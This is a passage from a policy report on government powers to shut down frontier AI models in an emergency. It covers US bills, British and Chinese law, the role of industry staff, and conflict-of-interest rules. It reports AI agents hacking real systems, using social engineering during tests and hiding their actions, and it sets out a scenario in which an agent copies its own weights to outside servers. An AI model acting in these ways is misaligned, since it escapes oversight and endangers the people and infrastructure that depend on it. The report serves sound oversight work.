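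Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. This would deter investors, but it is a poor threat during an emergency, because a government that needs a company's engineers to destroy a model should not dissolve the company first.

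The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. The summary's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet it already. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a narrower definition that the sponsors used at the bill's launch, an AI that exceeds humans across most domains. Under the summary's broader wording, the department might have to start by destroying products that millions of people use. A second part of the definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear but harder to test for.

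Several people inside the industry support the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Not all employees share their employers' commercial interests, so a government seeking advice in a crisis should hear from more than the people companies send.

### Prospects after the November elections

None of the three bills has passed either chamber. The Kill Switch Act is in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act is mainly in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Any that do not pass by 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

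Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

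On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, as caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the House. He wants to pass the bill before the new Congress begins and has called it a "common sense idea". He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could include the shutdown power if the Kill Switch Act fails.

The FRONTIER Act may lose its bipartisan authorship. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. Trahan now wants to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and to add rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to these changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte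 had hoped in September for a November hearing and a December floor vote.

Sanders and Casar wanted their ban to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. Democrats did win, but the president told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He is almost certain to veto the ban.

Some form of shutdown power has a better chance of passing. The administration has already shut down one model on doubtful legal grounds, so it might welcome clearer legal authority. It would probably object to the FRONTIER Act's limits on the president, the provisions developers have most reason to want. Congress could therefore grant the power without those limits.

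### Would a shutdown order work?

The most serious objection, which also applies to seizure, is that nobody controls every copy of a model. Some copies may be legal because the developer published the weights for anyone to download. The Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that run a model and sell access to it. The FRONTIER Act also binds anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, but that doesn't cover a stranger who only downloaded the weights.

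Lieu replies in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that "closed-weight" models, whose weights companies keep to themselves, are already hacking other companies. This is a good answer for incidents in which the model still runs on the developer's servers. If an agent breaks into a bank, for example, turning off the model behind it stops the agent, but this no longer works once the weights are somewhere else. A shutdown power is therefore useful mainly before a model escapes, so early detection matters much more than the size of the fines.

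Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use the power quickly even then. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that officials were more likely to use it in the wrong ways. He also worries that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The Hugging Face attack supports his point about speed. His worry about minimum standards is less convincing, because a company can exceed a minimum, and some developers have no binding commitment to halt a model.

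Supporters of the US "kill switch" bill argue that it would help innovation. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But braking mostly affects the people in the car, while shutting down a widely used model could interrupt hospitals, payment systems and the cyber defences that other companies need during the same attack.

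The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary limit an order to certain users or purposes, so he could leave a hospital connected while cutting off everyone else. But neither bill would require him to estimate the harm from a shutdown before ordering one. Moving a hospital to an earlier version also works only if somebody has tested the switch, and that version may have the same fault.

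Foreign customers also worry about a US "kill switch" over technology their countries depend on. In July the State Department asked American diplomats to push back on such talk, Politico noted, citing Reuters. Neither House bill requires the secretary to consult or even warn an allied government before turning off a model its hospitals use.

### Britain

British politicians have debated a similar power. A proposed amendment would allow a minister to shut down data centres or AI systems. Including data centres is an advantage over the Kill Switch Act because a minister could act against a copy of a model on rented servers without the developer's help. But shutting down a data centre is also less precise, because one centre may serve hundreds of unrelated customers and its operator may not know which machines are running the model.

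Without a specific power of this kind, ministers would probably turn to the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money, communications or health services, so a severe AI incident could easily qualify. Ministers must also believe that the need is urgent and that existing laws may not be enough.

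In Britain, the King formally makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations can ban activities and allow property to be requisitioned or destroyed. These powers seem broad enough to cover switching off servers. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days. Anyone who breaks them can go to prison for up to three months, and companies can challenge them in court.

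The Act gives industry staff no particular role, so ministers would have to decide during the emergency whom to ask and whom to instruct. Ministers did not use the Act's powers even for Covid-19. Parliament passed a new law instead, which took days, a tolerable delay in a pandemic. Domestic law also cannot solve the problem that most of the frontier models people in Britain use belong to American companies. A minister could disconnect British users or close a British data centre, but could not stop the same model from running in Virginia.

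### China

China handles AI incidents under its general emergency management system, which has four stages: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. The national emergency plan, which the government revised in 2025, covers AI security incidents alongside more familiar disasters. Officials grade most emergencies by severity, and the grade helps determine who takes charge. Local governments lead on smaller incidents, while the State Council, China's cabinet, leads on the largest. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, coordinates the response to serious network incidents.

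Developers have duties at each stage, mostly under laws on cybersecurity and generative AI:

1. **Prevention.** A company must have an emergency plan for network incidents. Before it launches a public AI service that could influence opinion, it must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.
2. **Monitoring.** It must watch its network for problems and keep logs for at least six months.
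3. **Response.** It must activate its plan, limit the damage and report serious network incidents, usually within hours. If its model generates illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and tell the authorities.
4. **Recovery.** It must send officials an account of the causes, the damage and the lessons.

In China, company staff are operators and, when officials ask, advisers. Regulators can require a developer to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help during an inspection. With the State Council's approval, authorities can also restrict network communications in a region during a major security incident. They can use these powers without a formal state of emergency, which only the State Council or the standing committee of the national legislature can approve.

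The Chinese system has a clearer chain of command than the American one, and officials can act without first finding a law that mentions AI. But many of the detailed duties it imposes concern illegal content and network security rather than models that resist their developers. A company can ask for a review of an official decision or sue, but the courts answer to the Communist Party and are unlikely to stop an emergency order. Local officials may also hesitate to report an incident that makes them look bad, as happened in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

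| Law or bill | Who declares the emergency | Who gives the order | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Homeland Security secretary, by finding a covered incident | The same secretary, through CISA | The developer; CISA checks |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Commerce secretary, by finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The same secretary | The developer and anyone acting with it |
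| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Nobody; the ban always applies | The new AI department | Developers, under the department's supervision |
| Civil Contingencies Act (Britain) | Ministers, by making emergency regulations | Ministers or people they authorise | Whoever the regulations name |
| Emergency management system (China) | Local governments or the State Council, depending on severity | The government in charge, with the relevant regulators | Developers and network operators |

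## Do officials need industry staff to act well and in time?

Whichever department gets the power to shut a model down, the developer's own engineers will almost certainly carry out the order. The strong case for giving industry staff a bigger role than that mainly supports having officials listen to them and letting them keep operating the systems. Very little of it supports letting staff decide what companies must do. The case rests on claims that are mostly true. Staff know details of their systems that nobody has written down, have the access needed to change them, and can tell whether an order will work. They can also act while an official is still waiting for a briefing.

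### What staff know

Most frontier research happens inside the companies, so officials who rely on public information are usually looking at old models. In October 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models that it had finished training since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees who used the most capable one told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. Still, an official handling an accident involving that model would have been asking about a system they had probably never used.

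METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much an outsider can miss by reading only what a company publishes. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models pursuing unintended goals was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an official who had read only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

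METR got much more access for two reports that it published on 5 November. It spent about 11 weeks with internal data and also interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The small difference matters because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by July, although the risk of catastrophe was still low.

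METR's researchers learned all this without working for Anthropic. They needed documents, data and the chance to question staff, which supports giving officials access and advice more than giving industry staff official jobs. But 11 weeks is far too long in an emergency, so officials would need the access beforehand.

Officials could not rely on METR's published work instead, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Those are fair reasons to keep the details from competitors,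 but weak ones for keeping them from an official bound to secrecy. They are also reasons to be careful about which companies' employees advise that official, since Anthropic would not want an engineer on loan from a rival to read its data.

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority. METR's findings were useful, but it made them at Anthropic's invitation, and an official in an emergency would want access that the company could not withdraw.

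Staff do not always know their own systems, either. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models getting into real computers during hacking tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts the search had missed, which they came across in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A security blog's summary of the risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had also just disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter.

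Inside knowledge is often the ability to find something out quickly once someone asks the right question. No government team could have searched 481 million transcripts without the company's tools, but the January incident came to light only after an outsider's request.

This kind of knowledge matters most to operators, who may have to fix an undocumented fault at any hour. It does much less to qualify someone as a supervisor, because an OpenAI engineer knows OpenAI's quirks but not Google's, and a supervisor has to give orders to both companies. METR may have a better view of the industry as a whole. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and told it how they monitored internal AI use.

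### Who can reach the controls

Normally only a developer's staff can log in to its systems, and companies also own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

This makes company staff the obvious operators. The government could demand its own logins, but an official who used them twice a year would be more likely to break something than to fix it, and every extra login gives hackers another way in.

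Government evaluators can do a fair amount without controlling the live service. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and reported that the agent had taken actions nobody had authorised. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes an incident in the British institute's testing in which a Claude agent used social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Public employees can therefore run a frontier model and recognise dangerous behaviour, though they can evidently have the same kind of accident as the companies.

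Officials can also call on staff at the cloud companies whose data centres run many of the models, as long as somebody can tell those staff which machines to disconnect.

Access to an AI system gives engineers a practical veto, because an order has no effect if none of them will carry it out. It doesn't give anyone the right to decide, and it has little bearing on who should give advice, since an engineer can explain a system without being logged in to it.

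### Will the order work?

Company staff are usually the best people to ask whether an order is feasible. If somebody who knew how Anthropic checked its users had read the draft of the June export control order, the Commerce Department might have realised that barring foreigners would cut off everyone. An operator should also be able to tell officials that an order is failing while it is still being carried out. But a supervisor from the industry would be judging the feasibility of his own orders, or of orders that hurt his own company, and the car makers of 1941 showed how unreliable that judgement can be.

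Officials can avoid part of this problem by asking for a demonstration. If a company claims it needs a day to move customers off a model safely, the company can move a few of them on a quiet Sunday while an official watches.

Advice about switching a model back on is harder to check. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a runaway system from neutralising it, and warns that lifting the restrictions too early returns responders to the original situation. The developer's engineers would know best what they had searched, but their company would be losing revenue every hour while the model stayed off. It seems sensible to call in an outside evaluator at this stage, because there is more time by then.

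### Acting before the briefing

Industry staff can act quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) mentions an OpenAI case in which a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Few officials could have joined a call in the first 18 minutes.

OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise the alert about the attack on Hugging Face. Being inside the company helps only if the monitoring works and the person on duty is allowed to stop a test. That supports letting operators halt their own company's tests and having advisers on call at night. It does not strengthen the case for industry supervisors, because an order to several companies takes time whoever gives it.

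### What the preparedness studies recommend

A 2025 study by Somani and colleagues for the research organisation RAND found that detecting a loss of control depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. The study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments share information and track computing resources.

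It recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them regularly. Governments should consider compulsory reporting and should give developers' employees protected ways to disclose problems. Protected disclosure would be useful during an emergency as well as before one, because an official could hear from an engineer whose managers had decided that a warning was not serious.

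The study also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices, which is another reason to put early detection first.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper covers what to do after a problem is detected, and recommends different responses to accidents and adversaries. An accident might be a group of AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. For accidents, he wants circuit-breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices collapse. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. An adversary is an AI working against its operators. For adversaries, he wants a planned series of steps, with increasingly senior people authorising each one, and nobody reversing a step until they have verified that the threat is contained.

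He also sorts incidents by how much the response would disrupt:

| Class | What the response involves | Who could plausibly order it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Measures within a single facility, such as isolating a system | The developer |
| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions or parts of the network | An official with authority over several companies |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power | The head of government |

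The last column is an inference, although the paper does call for the highest political authorisation in Class 2. He argues that a response should move up a class when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the harm the response would cause. He thinks that without much stronger regulation, only developers are likely to stop an adversarial AI while it is still a Class 0 problem. He therefore wants them to write their own incident plans, with internal circuit-breakers and procedures for reporting worrying behaviour.

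The weak point is the paper's distinction between accidents and adversaries. An engineer who has been looking at an alert for three minutes will rarely know which she is dealing with, and the paper acknowledges that it does not explain how to tell. It would be simpler to base the first response on how much harm a false alarm would do. An internal test would then be stopped automatically, but a person would decide whether to disconnect a hospital.

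Either way, officials and companies need to agree in advance on what triggers a response. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a graded scale. At Level 2, a few isolated incidents have occurred in real use, or several research findings point to the same problem. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, systems are hiding what they do, and there is measurable harm. The scale would be useful for deciding when to put more people on call, but too slow for triggering a shutdown, because IST placed this summer's incidents at Level 2 and the Hugging Face attack was over before anyone could rate it.

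### Reporting deadlines

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, normally gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, but only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Congress has not passed the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, so the nearest thing to a national deadline is the Super Intelligence Force's demand for "immediate" disclosure.

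Both states' usual reporting deadlines are long compared with how quickly a software attack can unfold. A developer that discovered a three-day attack like the one on Hugging Face at its start could wait until the attack ended and still report on time in New York. In California, it could wait another 12 days unless somebody was in danger.

Shorter deadlines would not have helped much in July, though, because the delay came before OpenAI discovered its part in the attack. The company announced its involvement a day after discovering it, well within either state's limit. The delay in Anthropic's January incident also came before discovery, which took the company about seven months.

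Written reports mostly help investigators and other companies that might have the same flaw. To respond, officials need a phone call within the hour, even if the company is still unsure what has happened. A duty to phone about every suspicion would give them too many false alarms, so the duty should cover only a short list of events, such as model weights leaving the company's network without an explanation.

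### A 72-hour example

Suppose at midnight on a Friday, an AI agent doing routine work inside a frontier developer starts copying its weights to rented servers at two cloud companies, one in Virginia and one in Ohio. The Virginia copy is complete after 2 hours and the Ohio copy after 5. After 24 hours, the Virginia copy moves to servers abroad. The same model schedules operations for hospitals in four countries.

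In this scenario, a monitor sends an alert after 15 minutes, and an engineer starts reading it three minutes later. New York's law is in force, and Congress has given an official the power to order both the developer and the cloud companies to act. The official may have secondees, who are company employees lent to the government for a fixed period. The first few times follow the OpenAI case, and the rest are invented.

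| | Company acts and reports later | Official decides with secondees | Official decides without secondees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government hears about it | Hour 70 | Hour 1 | Hour 1 |
| Transfers stop | Hour 3 | Hour 6 | Hour 16 |
| Complete copies outside | Virginia | Virginia and Ohio | Virginia and Ohio |
| Staff trace the copies | Hour 10 | Hour 11 | Hour 26 |
| Cloud companies switch them off | Too late | Hour 14 | Hour 29, Ohio only |
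| Hospitals | Stay on the suspect model | Switch to an earlier version at hour 20 | Lose the service at hour 16, get an earlier version at hour 30 |

When the company acts alone, its engineers stop the transfers before the Ohio copy is finished. They trace the Virginia copy by hour 10, but the cloud company's lawyers want a request from the authorities before they cut off a customer. The developer's own lawyers want to know more before they call anyone. They decide that California's 24-hour rule does not apply because nobody is in imminent danger, and they report at hour 70, just before New York's deadline. By then the Virginia copy has been abroad for almost two days.

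With secondees beside her, the official understands the alert within an hour of the company's call. She still has to find a government lawyer and get her superior's approval, so her order to stop the transfers arrives at hour 6, after both copies are complete. From then on she does better than the company did, because she can order both cloud companies to act and the secondees know that an earlier version of the model can handle the hospital schedules.

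Without secondees, she gets the same phone call but has only the company's account of what is happening. If she accepts it, she loses little time, but the company's staff are still advising her, by phone. If she wants to check it, the lawyers argue until hour 9 about access to the logs, and her analysts need until hour 15 to understand the logs. She cannot tell which parts of the service are safe, so she orders the whole model shut down.

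An order agreed in advance would help the most. If the developer had standing instructions to cut off any unexplained transfer of weights at the first alarm, both transfers would end within 20 minutes and neither copy would be complete. It would then matter much less who was in charge. The developer would sometimes interrupt a legitimate transfer, but the engineers could restart it in the morning. A duty to phone the government, also agreed in advance, would remove nearly all of the 60 hours between tracing the Virginia copy and reporting it.

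Standing access to the logs would remove the eight hours of legal argument, and drills would remove most of the six hours the analysts spent learning to read the logs. With both, the official without secondees would do about as well as the official with them. Drills would also speed up the hospitals' switch, because somebody would already have tested it. Secondees therefore partly substitute for preparation, which makes them useful to a government that has not prepared.

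Some delays would remain, because tracing copies takes hours however often people have rehearsed it, and the decision about the hospitals is worth taking time to debate. Secondees would still help with questions that the drills had not covered, though METR's staff or former employees of the developer could answer some of them too.

Once the Virginia copy is abroad, the official needs someone in another country with a similar power. Chatham House, the British international affairs institute, argues for crisis protocols that institutions can activate without waiting for a new agreement between governments, and suggests that the UN's digital technology office could develop them for cross-border AI incidents. That office could not switch off a server itself, but it could keep a current list of who in each country has the power to do so.

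The example optimistically assumes that the alarm works. If the alarm had taken eight days, as it did at OpenAI in July, the Virginia copy would have been abroad for a week before anyone could decide how to respond.

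## Can conflicts of interest be controlled in a crisis?

People from a frontier developer who advise or join the government in an emergency have conflicts of interest through their shares, careers and loyalties. US law is fairly strict about such conflicts for federal officials, but the rules mostly concern money and don't cover some of the people a government would want help from. The surest remedy is to keep a conflicted person out of the matter, but the government then loses the expertise it sought.

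### Conflicts in frontier AI

The most obvious conflict is owning shares in one's own company. Many employees of frontier developers hold much of their wealth in such shares, and Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) noted how much money the leading laboratories and their investors stand to make from going public. Halting a company's main model could wipe out part of that wealth. But shareholders also have a strong reason to want an escaped model stopped if it might cause a disaster that bankrupts the company.

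Power over a rival is also valuable. Customers who lose one frontier model will mostly move to another, so an OpenAI engineer who recommends shutting down an Anthropic model helps OpenAI, even if the advice is right. He might also learn how Anthropic trains its models, and he would still know it when he went back to his old job.

Some conflicts of interest come from a person's career plans or past decisions. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. An engineer who approved a test that went wrong has a reason to prefer explanations that make the accident seem unforeseeable, and her employer's lawyers may have told her to say as little as possible.

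The hardest conflict to control is commitment to a view of AI risk. People often join a developer because they share its beliefs about how dangerous AI is and who should build it. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Someone who believes that might accept a very disruptive shutdown on thin evidence, while a colleague who thinks such fears are absurd might wait too long to act. Neither would be acting for money, and either could be right about the risk. A government can't find experts with no opinion about AI, but it can consult experts whose opinions differ.

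These conflicts affect different people to different degrees:

- Executives usually have the most money at stake, owe duties to their shareholders and may be responsible for the incident. They are useful as representatives of their companies but poorly placed to hold public authority.
- Safety researchers may be readier to report bad news, but they often own shares too, and the company can dismiss them.
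- Secondees expect to return to their company, which will then decide their pay and promotion.
- Former staff can sell their shares and speak more freely. Some have a grievance against their old employer or a new cause, and what they know goes out of date quickly when developers train several new models a year.

### What federal law covers

The main rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, prohibits an executive branch official from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which he knows he has a financial interest. An order to halt one company's model would clearly be a particular matter. Taking part includes giving advice, making a recommendation or investigating. Section 208 is therefore much stricter than the Lever Act of 1917, which let businessmen recommend contracts if they disclosed their interest.

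Section 208 also treats the interests of an official's spouse, his minor children, any organisation that employs him and any organisation with which he is negotiating for a job as his own. A secondee who is still a developer's employee therefore has a conflict of interest over that developer even if she owns no shares in it. The Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016) requires an official to stand aside if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on any of these interests. An official who breaks the rule can be imprisoned for up to a year, or up to five years if he did so wilfully.

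| Conflict | Does section 208 cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Shares in one's own company | Yes |
| Power over a rival | Yes, if the official's own company would directly and predictably gain |
| Access to a rival's secrets | No, although another law makes it a crime for officials to leak trade secrets |
| Future employment | Only once the official is negotiating or has an arrangement |
| Liability for the incident | Yes, if the official or a current employer could have to pay |
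| Commitment to a view of AI risk | No |

An official can get a conflict-of-interest waiver in two main ways. The person who appointed him can decide in writing, in advance, that his interest is too small to be likely to affect his integrity. For temporary officials on federal advisory committees, the appointing official can instead certify that the government's need for them outweighs the potential conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* explains that these committees may only advise and an official has to make the decision, so this second kind of waiver could not let anyone vote on a shutdown. Agencies must give the public a copy of either waiver on request, with some exceptions, so they would find it harder to keep one secret, as the Fed did with Stephen Friedman's during the financial crisis.

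Special government employees, the temporary officials who can keep private jobs, have to obey section 208 like everyone else. But they and officials who serve without pay are exempt from section 209, which prohibits private employers from paying officials for their government work. A developer could therefore lend the government an engineer and keep paying her full salary, much as General Electric could with its dollar-a-year men.

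The Pentagon has a separate scheme for exchanging staff with companies. People seconded from companies must obey section 208 and may not see non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their employer. Both restrictions are reasonable, but they would prevent a frontier developer's secondees from advising on their own company's model or seeing much of a rival's. In an AI emergency, those secondees could do little except explain how such models generally work.

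Section 208 mostly does not apply to contractors, which is why Moncef Slaoui could keep his GSK shares while he advised Operation Warp Speed. A procurement rule requires some contractors to screen staff who help the government buy things, but not staff who advise on whether to shut down a model. An agency in a hurry will be tempted to hire its experts as contractors. It could prevent most of the resulting conflicts of interest by writing the terms of section 208 into the contract.

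The rules for former staff are weaker. Federal conflict law mostly deals with an official's current assets and relationships and has only limited rules on past employers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government*. New officials should normally stay out of cases involving a former employer for a year, or for two if it gave them an unusually large payment when they left. Their agency can let them take part sooner, and probably would in an emergency.

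### The Celler inquiry

The government kept recruiting unpaid executives after the Second World War. By the 1950s officials called them WOCs, short for "without compensation". Many worked at the Business and Defense Services Administration, a Commerce Department agency with a division for each major industry. Men on leave from their companies often ran the divisions for their own industries.

Emanuel Celler, a Democrat from Brooklyn, chaired the House Judiciary Committee and its antitrust subcommittee. In the summer of 1955 the subcommittee held six days of hearings on these men's possible conflicts of interest, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955). In July 1956 it held another hearing to find out who had written a Commerce Department report on pulpwood and newsprint. Who wrote it mattered because readers would trust a government report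 on paper supplies more than one by paper companies.

The subcommittee's interim report of April 1956 concluded that the Commerce Department's leaders had virtually abdicated their responsibility and in many cases automatically approved decisions industry had already made. Democrats ran the inquiry and a Republican was president, so some of the report's harshness was probably political. But some people in the administration also had doubts. When Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks planned about 20 advisory councils, each representing an industry, a Justice Department lawyer asked what they might recommend. The Commerce Department replied that the oil council would probably advise keeping a tax allowance for oil producers. According to Time, the lawyer warned the attorney general's office that Weeks was creating a built-in business lobby.

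Weeks did issue a code of conduct for his 45,700 employees, which he had begun long before the row in Congress. One rule, reported in Time's *government code of honor*, barred them from decisions about anyone who had employed them in the previous two years, a longer period than is usual today.

On 9 August 1955, four days after the summer hearings ended and before Celler's report came out, Congress tightened the rules on unpaid executives in the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1955*. Celler's subcommittee later held hearings on conflict-of-interest law in general, and in 1962 Congress rewrote that law and created section 208.

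### Unpaid executives and the executive reserve

Most of the 1955 rules survive in section 710 of the Defense Production Act. The president may employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay, but salaried officials should do the work as far as possible. An unpaid executive can do more than advise only if the post needs experience the government can't get from a full-time paid employee. Even then, he may only advise on policy. The agency head must certify that the agency could not find a qualified person to take the job on a salary, and must publish the executive's name, position and private employer.

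Section 710 is a good answer to Donald Nelson's 1942 argument that he needed executives who stayed on their companies' payrolls. An agency must first try to hire someone on a government salary, and the executives it borrows don't make policy.

The public learns less about these executives' finances than it used to. *Executive Order 10647* (1955) required them to publish a list of the companies they owned shares in and update it every six months. Since 1992, many have been able to file a confidential report instead. For an adviser from a frontier developer, shareholdings are probably what the public most needs to know. However, in 2009 Congress removed the provisions that had exempted unpaid executives from some conflict laws, so section 208 now applies to them in full.

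Section 710 also lets the president train a reserve of executives for "executive positions in Government" during a national defence emergency. The limits on unpaid staff do not clearly apply to reserve members who take paid posts, so a president could use the reserve to put people from AI companies in charge of overseeing the industry. These appointees would still have to obey section 208. An agency using the reserve well would recruit people who had already left industry, or who had agreed to resign and sell their shares when called.

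Section 710 is one of the parts of the Act that could lapse on 11 December. If it did, the government could still bring in executives as special government employees, but without section 710's rule that they may only advise on policy.

### A vote worth $200,000

Suppose Congress has created a panel of five officials that can halt an AI model, and a developer has lent the panel one of its engineers, who owns $4 million of the developer's shares. The panel has to vote on halting the developer's main model, and everyone expects a halt to reduce the share price by 5%. If she votes for the halt and it passes, she loses $200,000, about a year's pay at the top of the ordinary federal scale.

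She could disclose her shares. This takes a minute and lets the others allow for her bias, but they won't know how much to allow. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimates were too high. When those advisers disclosed their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment can't show how an engineer would behave in an emergency, but it is a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone. Even if she disclosed her shares, Section 208 would still forbid her to vote.

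Recusal, or standing aside, works immediately and keeps her $200,000 from influencing the decision. But because section 208 also covers advice, she has to leave the discussion, and the panel loses the only member who understands the model. The remaining four members might also tie. They could still phone her colleagues at the company, who can say what they think because they aren't officials. In this case, the government would have got more help from her if it had never appointed her.

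Selling the shares would remove the $200,000 loss, but she needed to sell them before she joined. If she sold on the night of the vote, she would be trading on secret information. Shares in a private company can also take months to sell. If nearly all of the $4 million was profit, she would owe about $950,000 in federal tax, because the tax deferral for officials who sell shares to avoid a conflict excludes special government employees. She might have paid that tax eventually anyway, but many people would refuse the job rather than pay it now. She would still be the developer's employee, so she could not vote unless she resigned, as William McAdoo's railway managers had to.

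Finally, she could ask for a waiver. The official who appointed her would have to find that the interest was too small to be likely to affect her integrity. That might be plausible if she were worth $500 million, but not if the shares were most of what she owned. A waiver would keep her expertise on the panel and make her vote legal, but she would still lose the money.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves | What it costs |
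| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | The panel knows about her shares | The $200,000 loss and the ban on voting | A minute |
| Recusal | She has no influence on the vote | The same problem at the next vote | Her expertise, and perhaps a tie |
| Selling the shares | Her own $200,000 loss | Her job and her employer's interests | Weeks or months, a tax bill and some recruits |
| Waiver | The ban on voting | The $200,000 loss | Days, unless drafted in advance, and some public trust |

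A panel member with $4 million in shares of one AI company would have a conflict of interest even when the panel voted on a rival's model. If halting that model raised the value of her shares by 3%, she would gain $120,000. She would therefore have to stand aside from nearly every important vote the panel took.

The best solution is to give her a different role. She could stay at the company and advise the panel openly as a company employee, with her shareholding on record and an outside evaluator checking what she says. If the panel needs a member with her background, it should appoint someone who resigned and sold their shares months earlier.

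### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

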